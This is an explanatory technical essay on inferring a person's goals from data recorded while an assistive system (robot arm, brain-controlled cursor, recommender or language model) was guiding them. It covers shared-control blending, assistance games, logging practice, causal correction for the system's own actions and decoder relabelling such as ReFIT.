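# Learning a person's goals from data the assisting system helped to produce

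## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Machines that help people act need an estimate of what those people want. A robot arm on a wheelchair has to move towards the right object and a brain-controlled cursor towards the right button, while a recommender or a language model has to offer something its user will find good. Designers usually build the estimate from records of use, but by the time there are enough records to learn from, the machine has been helping for weeks, so the records reflect its earlier guesses as well as the person's wishes.

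Suppose a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and has opened the fridge so often that the arm has learned to finish the movement for them. Today they want a cup. They push the stick towards it, but the software classifies the push as the start of another trip to the fridge, and the arm swings over and opens the door. In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) analyse this kind of false positive for an arm that retrains between sessions on its recorded data. At each moment, their system records the arm's position and the joystick command, but not the robot's assisting action. A simpler system would record the arm's actual movement as if the person had commanded it, and its next version would learn from that movement as another successful trip to the fridge.

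It is unclear whether that record shows the person's goal or the system's. The arm ended up at the fridge, but the joystick pointed at the cup, at least at first. After a few seconds of fighting the arm, the person may have let go of the stick or settled for milk, so from then on even the joystick trace is a poor guide to what they originally wanted.

The principal is the person whose goals the system should serve. Guidance is anything the system does that shapes what the principal does, sees, chooses or says, such as pulling the arm, nudging the cursor, picking the ten films on the screen or writing the draft. The goal model is the system's learned estimate of what the principal wants. Self-guided data are records of behaviour from periods when the learning system was giving guidance, and unassisted data are records from periods when guidance was off.

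### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Why not just ask? For some users, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), stating a goal is difficult or impossible, people who control a device through a brain interface among them. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, add that goals often lie on a continuum (where to set an object down, how big a bite to cut), so that nobody could name one precisely. Systems therefore infer goals from behaviour, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule. It starts from a list of candidate goals g with prior probabilities p(g), and updates them on the behaviour so far, ξ:

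p(g | ξ) = p(ξ | g) p(g) / Σ_g′ p(ξ | g′) p(g′)

The term p(ξ | g) is the probability of this behaviour if g were the goal. Computing it takes a model of how people act on their goals, and the usual choice is the noisily rational chooser, who picks better actions more often but not every time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the general form. If a person with goal g chooses from a set of options C, and r_g(c) is the reward of option c under that goal, then

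P(c | g) = exp(κ r_g(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(κ r_g(c′)), with the sum running over all options c′ in C.

The number κ is the person's degree of rationality. At κ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as κ grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

For example, suppose the fridge has been the goal nine times out of ten, so p(fridge) = 0.9 and p(cup) = 0.1, and a push towards the goal earns 1 while a push towards the other object earns 0. With κ = 2, a person who wants the cup pushes towards it with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 88 per cent. Each push towards the cup multiplies the odds of the cup by e². One push raises the probability of the cup from 10 to 45 per cent, a second to 86, and a third to 98. With κ = 0.5, which describes a person who pushes much less accurately, the system needs four pushes to reach 45 per cent.

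According to Javdani and colleagues, most earlier systems waited until they were confident of a single goal before helping. In a feeding experiment they ran, one such method assisted only 31 per cent of the time on average and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. Their alternative moves towards all the likely goals at once, weighting each by its probability. Users reached their goals faster with it and used the joystick less. However, the system's guesses also affect the recorded data from the first moments, when they are least reliable.

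The calculation is only as accurate as its model of the person. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user has one fixed goal and acts on it without considering the assistance. They feed only the user's inputs into Bayes' rule, because the robot's confidence in a guess would otherwise grow as it acted on that guess. But the user's inputs can still depend on the assistance. A user may push harder because the arm is pulling the wrong way, or wait to see where it goes, and a model of someone acting alone with random errors does not describe either behavior.

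We know something about how much a wrong model of the person harms inference. In *Human irrationality* (2021), inference that assumed noisy rationality did far worse than inference with the correct model when the person erred in some other way, such as by looking only a short distance ahead. In many cases, a model with the right type of error was good enough even if its parameter was wrong. This is encouraging for shared control, but only if someone works out how guidance makes a person's behavior depart from rationality.

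Jeon and colleagues identify a second weakness, the set C. When a person compares two options on a screen, C is those two options. When a person demonstrates a movement, C is every movement they could have made, which nobody writes down. A wrong C can make the inference wrong. Guidance changes C. If the joystick accounts for only a third of the arm's motion, most movements are no longer available to the person, and a formula that treats them as rejected options will produce false conclusions.

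### Three ways to learn from the records

Imitation learning copies behaviour without inferring its goal. From pairs of a state and the action someone took in it, the system fits a policy, a rule from states to actions, that reproduces those actions. Jonnavittula and colleagues, for instance, minimise the squared difference between the joystick command and the policy's output. A policy that strays from the demonstrated path soon reaches states for which it has no examples. The common remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the policy run while an expert corrects it and adds the corrections to the training set, which already makes the data self-guided.

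In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the robot carries out a mixture of the person's action and the policy's during a correction. The mixture becomes the training example, on the assumption that it is an action worth learning. This is similar to the matching assumption, that what the system carried out is what the person intended. On two real-world tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag, robots trained this way succeeded on their own at least 30 percentage points more often than robots whose corrections came from the person alone. Two of the researchers supplied the corrections for that comparison, and data from novices gave smaller gains. Everyone involved knew what the tasks were, so the experiment shows that mixed actions can teach a known task well, but not what they teach when the goal is unknown.

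In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. A recovered reward can carry over to situations that nobody demonstrated, such as the same kitchen with the cup on another shelf. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Jordan Alexander gives the extreme case in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018): if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Self-guided data add a more plausible wrong answer, because a path that the arm mostly drove will fit the goal the arm was heading for, whatever the person wanted.

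Preference models learn from choices. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and marked the one they preferred. The model gives each option a score r and predicts

P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisily rational chooser with two options and with κ absorbed into the scale of the scores. The person picks an option 73 per cent of the time if it scores 1 higher than the other, and 88 per cent of the time if it scores 2 higher. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so comparisons cannot show whether any option was good, only how the options differ. Training raises the score of the chosen option relative to the rejected one by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the function that turns the score difference into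 the probability above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard method for language models. The preference model is called a reward model once another system trains against its scores.

### Shared control

In shared control the person and the system both move the same device. The commonest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

a = β a_R + (1 − β) a_H

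Here a_H is the command, which is the person's input alone; a_R is the system's own action; and a is the executed action, which is what the device actually does. The blending weight β runs from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the system alone). *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), a review, uses the same equation for cursors, robot arms and rehabilitation devices. Designers can fix β or let it vary, typically raising it as the system's confidence about the goal increases.

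In the kitchen example, let −1 be full speed towards the cup and +1 full speed towards the fridge. The person pushes the stick all the way towards the cup (a_H = −1), the system's action is full speed towards the fridge (a_R = +1), and β is 0.7. The executed action is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the arm moves towards the fridge at 40 per cent of full speed while the person pushes fully towards the cup.

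If both inputs weaken as the arm nears their respective targets, the arm stops where they cancel, short of the cup by β times the distance between cup and fridge. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove an error bound of this form for a robot fully convinced of the wrong goal. Designers often cap β for this reason. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps it at 0.8, so that the person always keeps some control. By the same arithmetic, a system stuck at that cap with the wrong goal would still stop the arm four fifths of the way from the cup to the fridge. Normally β falls before then, because the person's pushes lower the system's confidence.

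### Assistance games

The blending equation combines two inputs and leaves open what the inputs are for. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply that part with what researchers now mostly call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world. A parameter θ determines the reward, and the person knows θ while the robot does not. At each step both act, both observe the other's action, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world. The best pair of policies maximises the expected sum

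E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

with a_H and a_R the actions at step t and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because the robot's score is the person's reward, good play by the robot includes finding out θ, and good play by the person includes revealing it.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as though no robot existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the person's best strategy. In a small example of theirs, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ.

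A person with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips. Acting alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If every θ was equally likely beforehand, a robot that treats this as ordinary efficient behaviour can conclude only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1. Its best choice is then to make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but a robot that can interpret the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

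So a person who plays well chooses actions partly for their effect on the robot. The correct interpretation of an action then depends on the person's entire policy, since the same move can mean one thing from a teacher and another from someone just doing the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence as a distinctive feature of these games. The games are designed around this interaction, which makes the data self-guided by construction. The robot's actions help produce the states in which the person acts, and the person has seen those actions and may be responding to them. The data would be unassisted only if the robot did nothing.

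For years researchers solved only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in the block-building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Training required a simulated human builder, which was fitted by imitation learning. With the assistant's help, this builder completed 80 per cent of the house instead of 71, and needed 158 placing and breaking actions instead of 200. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. For simplicity, the simulated builder's choices depend only on its plan and the blocks now in place. It has no memory of the assistant's earlier behaviour, so it cannot come to trust the assistant or give up on it. The 2016 definition is also limited because it holds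 θ fixed, whereas *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference change from round to round.

### Three settings, and the trouble with switching guidance off

Most of the evidence on self-guided data comes from three settings. One is the brain-controlled cursor. Electrodes in the brain's movement areas record neural activity while a person with paralysis attempts or imagines a movement, and a program called the decoder turns that activity into cursor velocity. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who used such a system for both speech and cursor control at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. The neural signal is the person's command, and the decoder's translation of it is already an estimate by the system.

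For a paralysed user, there are no unassisted data in the strict sense. People who can move their arms can calibrate a decoder by making real movements while the system records their neural activity, as *Brain computer interface learning* describes. Paralysed users need a substitute. In *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, participants first watched a cursor move to targets by itself while they imagined or attempted the movement. They then controlled the cursor with computer assistance, and finally without it. The assisted stage can use the blending equation. In *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, the automatic part of the command always points at the target, which is possible because the experimenters chose the target.

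Prompted targets of this kind make it clear whose goal the record shows, but the user cannot use the device for anything else while following prompts. Prompting also has to be repeated because neural signals drift. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, found that after one to two weeks a decoder typically had a bias about 0.79 times as strong as the user's own push, enough to make control almost impossible. Card and colleagues cut the daily cursor calibration from about 17 minutes to 9 with a better decoder. Their speech decoder also trains on self-guided data, namely sentences from the man's everyday conversation that he confirmed as correct. Even with better decoders, prompts show only how a person's signals relate to a given target, not which targets the person would pick on their own.

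Guidance on a joystick-controlled robot arm is easy to switch off by setting β to 0, but the user then has to do all the steering. Jonnavittula and colleagues describe steering an assistive arm through every step of a task as mentally tedious and physically burdensome, and cite surveys in which disabled adults preferred sharing control to doing everything themselves. Data recorded without guidance is also distorted. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, the joystick had two axes, and users had to switch between three modes to cover the arm's movements. The resulting path reflects what the person could manage with the joystick as much as what they wanted.

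The remaining setting is any system whose outputs people choose among or rate, such as a recommender or a language model. The person's command is a click, a rating or a pick between two answers, and the system's guidance lies in which options it showed or wrote. This guidance can't be reduced by lowering a blending weight, because without the system there would be nothing to choose from. Unassisted data would have to come from elsewhere, such as what someone looked for with no recommendations on the screen, or an answer they wrote without the model. Written answers are slow to collect, and people can't write them for questions they ask because they don't know the answer.

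## Recording what the person did and what the system did

Unassisted data are scarce in all three settings, so most learning has to use sessions to which both the person and the system contributed. Those sessions are useful only if the software stored enough for an engineer to separate the two contributions afterwards.

At every step, the software should store the following together, against one clock.

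| Quantity | Robot arm or cursor | Recommender or language model |
|---|---|---|
| State, before anyone acts | Positions of the device and the objects around it | The page, document or conversation so far |
| Command (a_H) | The raw input, and the movement the software took it to mean | What the person typed, clicked, rated or dismissed |
| System's action (a_R) | The movement the system computed, even if it had no effect | Every option or suggestion shown, in order |
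| Executed action (a) | The movement sent to the device | The text or item that ended up in use |
| System's share | Blending weight β | Propensity, the probability with which the system showed each option |
| System's estimate | Goal probabilities, software version | Scores, model version |

Some of these can be calculated from the others. Rearranging the blending equation gives a_R = (a − (1 − β) a_H) / β. In the kitchen example, with a = 0.4, a_H = −1 and β = 0.7, the system's action is +1, full speed towards the fridge. Without β, a_R can't be determined, because β = 0.8 and a_R = 0.75 also give a = 0.4. When β is 0, a_R can't be recovered from the executed action, but it is still worth storing because it shows how often the system would have disagreed with a person who was steering alone.

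*HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) provides a log that comes close to this. In 480 trials, 24 people used a two-axis joystick to bring a fork on a robot arm over one of three marshmallows. Separate files hold the raw joystick signal, the movement it called for, the arm's position, and the marshmallows' positions. Another file records the probability the system gave each marshmallow of being the goal, along with the movement applied at that moment. The assistance condition, also in its own file, fixed β at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for the whole trial. At β = 1, the system used the joystick signal only to infer the goal.

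Timing problems can make even a careful log misleading. The joystick messages in *HARMONIC* arrived irregularly, so the researchers filled the gaps by repeating the last value 120 times a second. A repeated value looks the same as a person holding the stick steady. Readers can identify the copies in this dataset because their message headers do not change, but in a log without such a marker, missing data would look like intentional input.

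The signal that software labels as the person's command is often already an interpretation of their input. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021), people drive a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick, and a function learned from earlier demonstrations turns each press into a movement of the whole arm. In one version, the function also takes the system's current belief about the goal as an input. The same press can then produce different movements, so the movement that enters the blending equation as a_H already contains some guidance. Only the press comes entirely from the person, and its equivalent for a brain-controlled cursor is the raw neural recording. Some robots store only the joystick commands, which keeps the person's input separate from the system's but loses what the person was reacting to.

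Writing tools have no blending weight to record, but their logs can be just as detailed. *CoAuthor* (2022) is a dataset of 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from the language model GPT-3. It records each event's time, the editor's contents and whether the event came from the user or the system. Events include requesting, browsing, reopening, accepting and dismissing suggestions. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) replays these sessions character by character to count how much text each side inserted and deleted, and how much of the inserted text remained.

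Labelling only the finished product gives much less information. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard for marking the origin of code, sorts ranges of lines into human, AI, mixed and unknown. "Mixed" covers both a person's edits to AI code and AI edits to a person's code, and the format has no standard field for suggestions the programmer rejected. These labels may be enough for attribution, which is the format's purpose, but learning what the programmer wanted would require the rejections and the edits.

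### Four ways guidance gets into the data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) has the nearest published scheme. It sorts feedback loops in automated decisions, such as loans and admissions, by what the decision affects: who turns up next time, what those people are like, what the system measures about them, how things turn out for them, and which cases enter the next training set. In one person's records, the system's guidance can change four things: the situations the person reaches or the options on offer, the action, the label the person gives, and the goal.

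**Situations and options.** Pagan and colleagues give the example of crime-prediction software that registers crime only in the neighbourhoods that police patrol. Similarly, a film that the recommender never showed collects no clicks, even if the person would have liked it. To detect this, the log needs the state before each action and the full list of options, including the ones nobody chose, with their positions and propensities. The data provide no information about an option with a propensity of zero. Recording who stops using the system also helps. Pagan and colleagues describe speech assistants that work badly for non-native speakers, who give up on them, so the next version learns only from native speakers.

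Comparing guided sessions with unguided ones is a more reliable check when guidance is switched off at random, because people who decline suggestions may differ in many ways from people who accept them. *CoAuthor* contains 194 sessions with fewer than three insertions by the system. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* treats these sessions as a condition with minimal AI, but notes that the writers selected themselves into it.

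The system's effect on the action is the easiest to detect, provided the log records both the executed action a and the person's input a_H at the same moment and in the same units. The difference between them is what the system added.

People usually label data, by rating, correcting or confirming something, after seeing the system's answer. The man in the study by Card and colleagues confirmed sentences that the decoder had already produced, and someone in that position might accept a nearly correct sentence because fixing it takes effort. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, a lender charges a higher interest rate to an applicant whom a model rates as risky, which makes default more likely. A default would then match the prediction partly because the prediction raised the rate. The log should therefore record what was on the screen when the person gave the label, including any preselected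 answer, and how long they took. If the software also collects a random share of labels before showing its own answer, the gap between the two sets of labels measures how much seeing the answer changes them.

A change in what the person wants is the hardest change to detect, because a single session has no earlier version of the goal to compare with. Detecting one requires a record of what the system showed the person over weeks, and occasional measures of their preferences taken outside the guided sessions. Tagging each keystroke as the person's or the system's doesn't help. In *CoAuthor*, 13 per cent of the suggestions accepted in stories introduced a new name, such as a character's, and writers later reused 20 per cent of those names. The log correctly attributes the later typing to the writer, although GPT-3 introduced the name.

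### Whose actions count as evidence of the goal

Once the person's contributions are separated from the system's, the next question is which to use as evidence of the goal, first within a single session. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their system, CLIPS, assists a person who acts and occasionally gives an instruction, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys.

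CLIPS models the person as someone who works out a joint plan π for both parties to reach the goal g, acts on their own half of it, and sometimes puts part of it into words. The plan is noisily rational, in the sense of the formula for the noisily rational chooser, except that it covers pairs of actions, one for each party. Let s_t be the state at step t, u_t what the person says, and d_t whether they speak at all. Someone watching the pair from outside could then compute

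P(g, π | s, u, d, a_H, a_R) ∝ P(g, π) Π_t P(s_t | s_t−1, a_H,t−1, a_R,t−1) P(u_t, d_t | s_t, π) P(a_H,t, a_R,t | s_t, π)

The last factor asks how well the plan explains what both parties did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the assistant itself should compute something else:

P(g, π | s, u, d, a_H, do(a_R)) ∝ P(g, π) Π_t P(s_t | s_t−1, a_H,t−1, a_R,t−1) P(u_t, d_t | s_t, π) P(a_H,t | s_t, π)

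Only the last factor has changed. It now covers the person's action alone.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes seeing something happen from making it happen. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but if you push the needle down with your finger, you learn nothing about the weather. In a causal diagram, the operator cuts the arrows that lead into the thing you set and leaves the arrows that lead out of it. Here it cuts the arrows that run from the goal through the plan to a_R, so a_R is no longer evidence about the goal. It leaves the arrow from a_R to the next state, so a_R still appears in the factor for s_t, which describes how the world responds to actions and is the same for every goal.

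Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has not moved yet. If it uses the outside observer's formula, it treats its own idleness as evidence about the person's goal. Under a plan for a goal that needed help, it would have moved by now, so it concludes that the person is pursuing a goal that needs none, and stays idle. Suppose the model gives waiting a probability of 0.9 under a goal that needs no help and 0.3 under one that does. Then each idle step triples the odds that no help is needed, whatever the person is doing.

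An example with made-up numbers shows the error when the system is active. Goals A and B each start at 50 per cent. At each of three steps, the person gives a command that has probability 0.4 under A and 0.6 under B, and the system takes an action that has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Counting both the command and the action multiplies the odds of A by (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.2), or about 2.67, at each step. Counting only the command multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

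| Probability of goal A | Counting both actions | Counting the command alone |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After step 1 | 73% | 40% |
| After step 2 | 88% | 31% |
| After step 3 | 95% | 23% |

The person has leaned towards B throughout, but the system that counts both the person's commands and its own actions is almost certain of A. More data makes this worse. After ten such steps, that system would give A a probability above 99.9 per cent, while a system that counts only the commands would give it below 2 per cent. To cancel the first system's own contribution and keep it at 50 per cent, the person's commands would have to favour B by four to one at every step.

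Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give another argument for the same conclusion in a footnote, without causal notation. The assistant chooses its actions using its own policy, not the person's plan π. That policy uses the assistant's current estimate of the goal, which is based on commands it has already counted. Given those commands, the probability of a_R is the same whichever goal is the true one, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule.

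I think this version matters more for learning from logs, because it also covers an engineer who opens the log a month later. The first formula suits an outside observer like this engineer only when the assistant's actions reflect knowledge of the goal. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of moves built to take a human and a robot towards a chosen gem in a maze, so the robot's moves did carry information about the goal. A model that counted both parties' actions closely matched the guesses of human viewers (a correlation of 0.96). A deployed assistant has to guess the goal, so if the log already contains everything its guess was based on, its action adds no further evidence about the goal.

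The system's action is sometimes evidence of the person's goal. In assisted calibration of a brain-controlled cursor, the action reveals the goal because the experimenters set that goal. An assistant might also have used information missing from the log, such as the person's gaze. Its action would then be indirect evidence of the goal, though logging the gaze would be better. Storing the system's estimate and software version is useful because it lets the engineer check what the action depended on.

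Earlier work often counted the assistant's own actions, and not always by mistake. In *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), simulated cooks share out the chopping and plating without talking. Each cook keeps a probability for every way of dividing the jobs and updates it on everyone's actions, including its own, using only what a third party could see. This is reasonable for that problem because the cooks settle the division of labour between them as they go, so one cook's having started on the tomatoes gives them all good reason to expect that cook to finish. A principal's goal isn't settled in this way, since the arm's setting off for the fridge doesn't make the person want milk.

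### How far the experiments test the correction

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a maze of doors, keys and gems and on 25 in a simulated household. In the maze, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, against 0.55 for a version that used only the instructions and 0.31 for one that used only the person's actions. In the household, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The person and the assistant also reached the goal sooner with CLIPS than with any alternative for which the researchers measured plan length. Plans with those alternatives were on average 1.26 to 1.68 times as long.

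These experiments don't isolate the effect of the correction. The comparisons remove the instructions or the actions, or replace the method altogether, but none uses the outside observer's formula, which would have been easy to test. In these problems the person acts and speaks before the assistant steps in, so the setup is very close to the example with the idle assistant. The case for the correction therefore rests on the argument, which is strong as long as the assistant knows nothing about the goal beyond what it has already counted. The experiments also don't measure how much the error matters in practice.

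There is some evidence that commands given under guidance remain informative. In the main tests, the assistant fixed its estimate before it started helping. In a further run, it kept updating the estimate from the person's actions while it helped. In the maze, the version that used only actions then chose the correct form of help 88 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent. The person was simulated and followed a sensible joint plan whenever possible, so real users may be harder to interpret.

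Shared control had a version of this rule in the method of Javdani and colleagues. Newer systems such as *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) follow it, updating the probability of each goal g by P_t(g) ∝ P(a_H,t | s_t, g) P_t−1(g), where a_H,t is the person's command and s_t is the state. The 2026 system scores the person's last six commands by their similarity to what the robot's own policy would have done for each goal. A person who moves toward the right object in a way the robot would not can therefore lower the probability the system gives that object.

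### The command is also a reaction

Even with a_R removed from the evidence, it still affects the person, because their next command responds to a state that a_R helped to produce. The corrected formula partly accounts for this by using the probability of the command in the state where the person gave it. If the arm has drifted to the fridge and the person pushes back towards the cup, the formula can correctly count the push as evidence that they want the cup, provided that its model of people is accurate for someone in that position.

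In some states, a person's command gives no evidence about their goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that wrongly takes a tissue to be the goal and moves towards it by the most efficient route, which is also the direction of the cup. While the two lie the same way, a person who wants the cup has no reason to object. Their command is equally likely under either goal, so the probabilities of the goals don't change, however many of these steps the log contains. The paper's remedy is for the robot to exaggerate its path towards the tissue so that the person can see the mistake and correct it. That should make the command more informative, but it also makes it more clearly a reply to the robot, and a formula that assumes the person is carrying out their own plan will give the wrong strength for that reply.

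The simulated person in the CLIPS tests reacts in this way too. It stops cooperating and acts alone once the assistant's behaviour is ten times more likely under random movement than under the joint plan. CLIPS's own model of the person does not include this switch to acting alone. In one household problem where the assistant kept updating as it helped, the two got stuck in a livelock, where both kept acting but neither made progress.

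In conversations with language models, the model's replies have to stay part of the state, even when they should not count as something the user asked for. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that models rely too heavily on their earlier replies. In one real conversation, a user who had been given code for one method of plotting data asked for another method, and the model carried over a setting from its earlier code that broke the new version. With the earlier reply removed, it got the code right. But another user in their data wrote "The second one is not working" about references the model had supplied, and that message can't be understood without the model's reply.

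Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how a model's earlier replies affected its final answer. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply by the model with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Average scores rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but among tasks that the model either passes or fails, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Because the user's messages stayed fixed, the experiment can't measure how the replies affected the user. Li and colleagues point out that a real user who had received different replies might have written something else. Applying the do-operator to a joystick command has the same limit. The assistant no longer counts its own move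 towards the fridge as evidence of the person's goal, but the log still doesn't contain the push that the person would have made if the arm had stayed where it was.

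## Deciding when an executed action can stand for an intended one

Leaving the system's own actions out of the evidence deals with only half of the record. To retrain the system, an engineer also has to decide which movement each of the person's signals stood for. With a joystick, the direction of the push is usually a good enough guide. A brain-controlled cursor has no equivalent, because nobody can see the movement a paralysed person intends. The log contains neural activity, and the only movement in it is the cursor's path, which the decoder produced.

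An engineer who uses that path as the intention label is making the matching assumption, which combines three claims:

- The system carried out what it predicted.
- The person intended what the system carried out.
- The person behaves the same way with help as without it.

Suppose a person wants to move the cursor right at 5 centimetres a second. We write each velocity as (rightward speed, upward speed), so the intended movement is (5, 0). In each row of this table, one claim fails and the other two hold.

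| What happens | Prediction carried out? | Movement intended? | Same behaviour without help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoder reads the signal as (3, 4) and the cursor moves at (3, 4) | Yes | No | Yes |
| The decoder reads (3, 4), but a second program that helps to steer corrects the cursor to (5, 0) | No | Yes | Yes |
| The decoder reads (5, 0) and the cursor moves at (5, 0), but the person has learned that the software boosts rightward movements and tries only half as hard | Yes | Yes | No |

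If the decoder misreads the signal, the cursor's path is a wrong label, and retraining on it reinforces the mistake. When the second program corrects the cursor, the path is a correct label but the decoder's prediction is still wrong, so the log has to record the two separately. Half-hearted attempts are the hardest problem to notice because the label is correct for that session. A decoder trained on them learns to map half an effort to 5 centimetres a second. When the person later makes a full effort with the boost switched off, the cursor moves at 10 centimetres a second and overshoots.

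### Retraining on the cursor's own path

The simplest way to retrain a decoder starts with a first version, D, fitted to calibration data. The person uses it to steer to targets. At each moment the software records the neural activity n and moves the cursor at the decoded velocity v = D n. Afterwards the engineer looks for a new decoder D′ that minimises

Σ |D′ n − v|²

over all the recorded moments. But every v in the log is D n, so choosing D′ = D leaves no error at all. Retraining returns the decoder it started from, however many hours of data go in. If D reads attempts to move right as up and to the right, the log contains thousands of apparent confirmations of that reading.

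Many laboratories use a Kalman filter, which estimates velocity by combining a prediction from the previous moment with the new neural activity. The filter is usually fitted by predicting neural activity from velocity, so a refitted filter can differ somewhat from the old one, but the velocities used as its training labels are still the old filter's output.

In 2012 Gilja and colleagues introduced a different way of labelling the same data, called ReFIT (recalibrated feedback intention-trained Kalman filter). *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* (Merel, Carlson and colleagues, 2016) describes its two stages. A monkey first reaches with its real arm, and the researchers fit a decoder to the arm's movements and the neural activity. The monkey then uses that decoder to steer a cursor to targets. Before refitting the decoder, the researchers rotate each recorded velocity to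 point at the target, assuming the monkey was trying to get there throughout. They also set the velocity to zero when the cursor was inside the target, because the monkey had to hold it still there.

If the decoded velocity is (3, 4) and the target lies directly to the right, the speed is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the direction is about 53 degrees off target. Rotating the velocity toward the target gives the label (5, 0). The neural activity is unchanged, so the refitted decoder learns to associate it with moving right instead of up and to the right. If the cursor had already been inside the target, the label would be (0, 0).

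In ReFIT, the label's direction comes from the target, but its speed still comes from the old decoder. If a person was trying to move slowly while the decoder ran at a speed of 5, the label's speed is 5. ReFIT therefore assumes that executed speed matches intended speed everywhere except inside the target.

### How much relabelling has helped

*Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* (Kao, Ryu and Shenoy, 2017) reports that ReFIT improved on an ordinary velocity Kalman filter by about a factor of two. ReFIT, introduced in 2012, also changed the decoding algorithm, so relabelling may not account for all of the improvement.

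Later experiments with fingers produced smaller gains. Vaskov, Irwin and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter*, had two monkeys bend and straighten a virtual finger or group of fingers to reach targets. Because the movement was along a single line, velocities could not be rotated toward the target, so the researchers reversed any velocity that pointed away from the target and set velocities inside it to zero. They fitted the first decoder to about 300 trials with real fingers and refitted it after about 200 trials of brain control. The main experiments took 10 days with one monkey and 5 with the other. The refitted decoder raised the bit rate, a measure of speed adjusted for target difficulty, by 31 per cent in one monkey and 35 per cent in the other.

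Much of the improvement was in stopping. With the original decoder, the monkeys spent 46 per cent of each trial circling the target, and refitting cut that share by 28 per cent. The zero labels should have this effect, although the researchers also changed how the filter handled uncertainty about the finger's position. Refitting used trials with seven fixed targets, but performance also improved on targets at random positions, by 30 and 44 per cent. The software used the targets only for refitting, not during control.

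Willsey, Nason-Tomaszewski and colleagues applied the same idea to a neural network that moved two finger groups at once (*Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements*, 2022). They reversed the velocities that led away from the targets and trained the network for 500 more steps on the corrected labels. Over three days of testing in two monkeys, throughput was 35 per cent higher with the retrained network than with the original. It rose from 1.51 to 2.15 bits per second in one monkey, tested over two days, and from 1.20 to 1.43 in the other, tested on one day without alternating the two networks. The first monkey missed 13 of 629 targets with the original network and none of 772 with the retrained one.

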